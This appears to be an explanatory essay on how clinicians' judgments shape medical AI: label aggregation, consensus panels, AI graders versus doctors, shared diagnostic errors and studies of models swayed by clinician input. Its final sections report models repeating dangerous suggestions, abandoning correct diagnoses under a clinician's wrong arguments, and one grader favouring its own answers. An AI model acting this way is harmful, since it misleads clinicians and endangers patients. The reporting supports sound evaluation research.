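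In the intensive care study, a model trained on the consultants' majority-vote labels scored an F1 of 0.254 on the snapshots from Bern. When Sylolypavan and colleagues counted only the votes of consultants whose labels a model could reproduce well, the score rose to 0.438, higher than almost every model trained on one consultant's labels. They recommend checking whether each expert's labels are "learnable" before combining them.

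That check removes erratic labelling, but it also favours simple rules. The ratings of a consultant who looked only at the noradrenaline dose would be very easy to reproduce, while a consultant who weighed all six values subtly might fail. The test in Bern also gave credit only for the extreme ratings, A and E, which suits consultants who use them often. When the researchers combined five hours of predictions and used looser cut-offs, the selective vote was only slightly better than the full one.

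A *consensus panel* makes clinicians discuss their differences, which can expose careless mistakes and supply missing information. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) used this method in Rwanda for *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*. Five language models and local clinicians answered 524 questions written by community health workers. Six Rwandan doctors then evaluated the answers in two groups of three. In each group, two doctors independently rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, then met to discuss any scores more than one point apart, with the third leading the discussion.

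The panels could not resolve 18 cases, and the researchers dropped them. These may have been the most informative cases, because a disagreement that remains after discussion is unlikely to be a careless mistake. The researchers also kept no record of how the scores changed, so nobody can tell whether the doctors persuaded one another or gave in. A panel that reviews patterns should write down each member's first answer and the reason for any change.

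Researchers can also keep the disagreement. If three out of five clinicians accept an input, an engineer can penalise the model lightly for using it instead of allowing or banning it outright. Gennatas and colleagues designed a similar penalty, which weakens as clinicians' ratings vary more. But a three-to-two split doesn't show whether the two dissenters made a mistake or objected on principle. Some decisions are also all-or-nothing, such as whether to give a model the patient's race. Williams and colleagues point out that recording the full range of opinion takes many raters per answer and still doesn't establish which opinion is correct.

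### Can AI graders replace the panel?

Williams and colleagues gave five AI graders the same 11 criteria that Rwandan doctors used, with four examples of human scores. Each doctor's rating cost $9.17, while a rating by the most expensive AI grader cost about 12 cents. Claude 4.1 Opus, the best single grader, matched the doctors' scores on four criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient than the doctors on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was harsher on eight. The best combination of graders matched the doctors on five.

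Pairs of AI graders agreed with each other more (average kappa 0.53) than pairs of doctors did, even after the discussions (0.32). However, on a measure of agreement across each whole group, the doctors scored slightly higher. Pairs of one AI grader and one doctor agreed least (0.22).

The graders agreed most strikingly on demographic bias. Nearly all of them gave a perfect score to each of about 3,000 answers, while the local doctors found bias in some. No independent standard exists to prove the doctors right, and they had their own bias, rating answers written by people more favourably than the graders did. Still, graders that never report bias are no use for detecting it, however well they agree.

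The AI graders in Rwanda date from 2025 and worked from a simple prompt without local guidelines, but newer models still disagree with specialists. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and AI graders compared the same answers from several AI tools. The graders generally picked the same winner as the specialists but ranked the rest differently. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.47, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.27, and GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers, averaged −0.20. A review of 134 studies, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), did find moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, though reliability depended heavily on the task, the rubric and the model.

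### Errors that clinicians share

People can agree and still be wrong, as the AI graders perhaps were about bias. Suppose three clinicians each misjudge 20% of inputs. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong on only about 10% of inputs, because at least two of them have to be wrong on the same input. If all three learned the same mistaken rule from the same textbook, their kappa is a perfect 1 but the vote is still wrong on 20%, and adding more clinicians with the same training would not help.

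Finding an error that clinicians share requires comparing their decisions with something other than clinicians' judgment, such as what later happens to patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, made this comparison for emergency doctors using structured records of 246,265 visits to one hospital. A model estimated each patient's risk of a blocked heart artery from information available when the doctor decided whether to test for one.

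Doctors tested many patients at predictably low risk and missed others at high risk. They gave too much weight to symptoms, especially those typical of a heart attack. Patients who came in with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than others with the same predicted risk. Doctors gave too little weight to earlier laboratory results and vital signs. The model that best predicted their decisions used 49 inputs, while the one that best predicted the test results used 224.

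A review of inputs would not have exposed these errors, because the doctors misjudged how much weight to give chest pain. Chest pain does raise the risk of a blocked artery, so any panel would approve it as an input, and it would also satisfy a constraint on the direction of its effect. A panel might also reject many of the weaker inputs, which look trivial individually but together improve the prediction. For the 49 inputs in the simpler model, though, the weight doctors gave each one mostly matched how well it predicted the test result. Clinicians may therefore be better at confirming that an input matters than at ruling one out.

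Radiologists usually grade arthritis in a knee X-ray on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale. The scale was developed in the 1950s from a group of only white patients, according to The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis*. Black patients in the United States often report more pain than white patients with the same grade, so some researchers have looked for causes outside the knee, such as stress.

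Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations*, trained a neural network on knee X-rays to predict the pain patients reported instead of the radiologist's grade. The study used 2,877 people for training and 1,295 for validation, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*. *Assessing Pain Research* reports that the network predicted pain 61% better than the standard measures and accounted for about five times as much of the racial gap in pain. This suggests that much of the unexplained pain comes from something visible in the knee that the grading misses. The network's advantage depended on training data from a racially and socially diverse group of patients.

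If the researchers had trained the network to match radiologists' grades, it would have learned to overlook the signs that radiologists overlook. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* argues that training on clinicians' assessments limits a model to their current performance. Restricting a model to patterns that clinicians endorse can impose the same limit, because clinicians can't endorse a sign that their profession hasn't yet recognised.

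### Discovery or shortcut?

The obvious reply is that a pattern no expert can explain may equally be a shortcut. A network might predict pain by picking up clues to a patient's race or to the clinic that took the X-ray. It would then appear to explain the racial gap without having found anything wrong in the knee. Four kinds of evidence can help to tell a discovery from a shortcut:

- *Comparisons within groups.* Researchers can compare patients of the same race from the same clinic. If the network's score still tracks their pain, it is not just recognising race or the clinic.
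- *Results elsewhere.* A pattern that comes from one hospital's routine should weaken at a hospital with a different routine.
- *Outcomes that clinicians did not decide.* Deaths and patients' own reports of pain can reveal a shared error. A diagnosis made by the same doctors can't.
- *Differences in care.* If doctors treat similar patients differently, researchers can check whether acting on the pattern would have helped.

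Mullainathan and Obermeyer needed the last kind because their model lacked information that doctors had. For some patients they had the electrical recording of the heartbeat, and adding it to the model lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of them. Doctors who left an apparently high-risk patient untested had therefore often seen something reassuring. Assuming that the model was right whenever it disagreed with a doctor would have exaggerated the doctors' errors.

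Instead, the researchers looked at what happened to the patients. Among those at high predicted risk who had neither the test nor a heartbeat recording, 4.3% had a major heart problem within 30 days, about twice the 2% at which guidelines recommend testing. The researchers also compared shifts that tested more patients with shifts that tested fewer, since which shift a patient meets is largely a matter of luck. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts that tested least. Across all patients, the researchers found no detectable benefit.

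Differences in care could also have shown that treatment explained the lower death rate among asthmatic patients in the pneumonia records, which might otherwise be mistaken for a discovery. If some shifts had sent fewer of these patients to intensive care, researchers could have compared death rates between shifts without sending anyone home for an experiment. If every shift treats these patients alike, this comparison is impossible and the doctors' explanation is the best evidence available.

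### Wrong advice while a model is in use

All the feedback described so far changes a model, or how researchers test it, before anyone relies on its answers. Clinicians also influence a model when they add their own opinion to a case description. This doesn't retrain the model, but a mistaken opinion can still lead it to a wrong answer.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this with 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran eight models, some at several reasoning settings, for 21 versions in all. Each version listed possible diagnoses and next steps 20 times per case under each of three conditions:

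1. The model saw only the case.
2. It also saw an expert's list of diagnoses, which included the correct one, and sensible next steps.
3. It also saw a misleading list without the correct diagnosis, and next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest, some of them dangerous.

The instructions told the models to analyse the case independently and not to copy the clinician, but the expert's input still made all 21 versions more likely to list the correct diagnosis, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of this gain must come from copying, since the expert's list included the correct diagnosis. The misleading input lowered the rate of listing the correct diagnosis by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 versions. The rate for GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model tested, fell by 29.8 points, while the rate for Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

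The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. On average, a model repeated 32% of the potentially fatal ones in at least one of its 20 runs. Clinicians had rated how much harm each misleading next step could do, and two of them rated the same 114 steps. They agreed on 78%, with a kappa of 0.72, far higher than the kappa for the intensive care consultants' models. Where the two differed, the researchers kept the more severe rating, which avoids understating a danger but may overstate some.

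Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut that figure to 5%, while retaining 73% of the expert's helpful steps. This filter is a majority vote among one model's answers and, like a vote among clinicians, it removes occasional errors but not consistent ones. GPT-4o still repeated 30% of the potentially fatal suggestions after the filter.

The researchers tested a simpler remedy on three models by adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning. This recovered most or all of the lost accuracy without reducing the benefit of expert input, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

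In a further test, a simulated clinician argued with the model about its final diagnosis. GPT-4o always changed a wrong diagnosis when the clinician argued for the correct one, but it also changed a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning changed only about 6% to 7% of its correct diagnoses, but it also changed only 26% to 28% of its wrong ones when given a valid correction. A change in the model's answer is therefore poor evidence that the clinician was right.

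These models are no longer the latest, and a medical student wrote the misleading suggestions and an experienced clinician checked them. But Lopez and colleagues found similar effects when they gave GPT-4o real opinions from clinicians in another study who had missed the diagnosis. For models that are easily swayed, they advise asking the model for its list of diagnoses before telling it what the clinician thinks.
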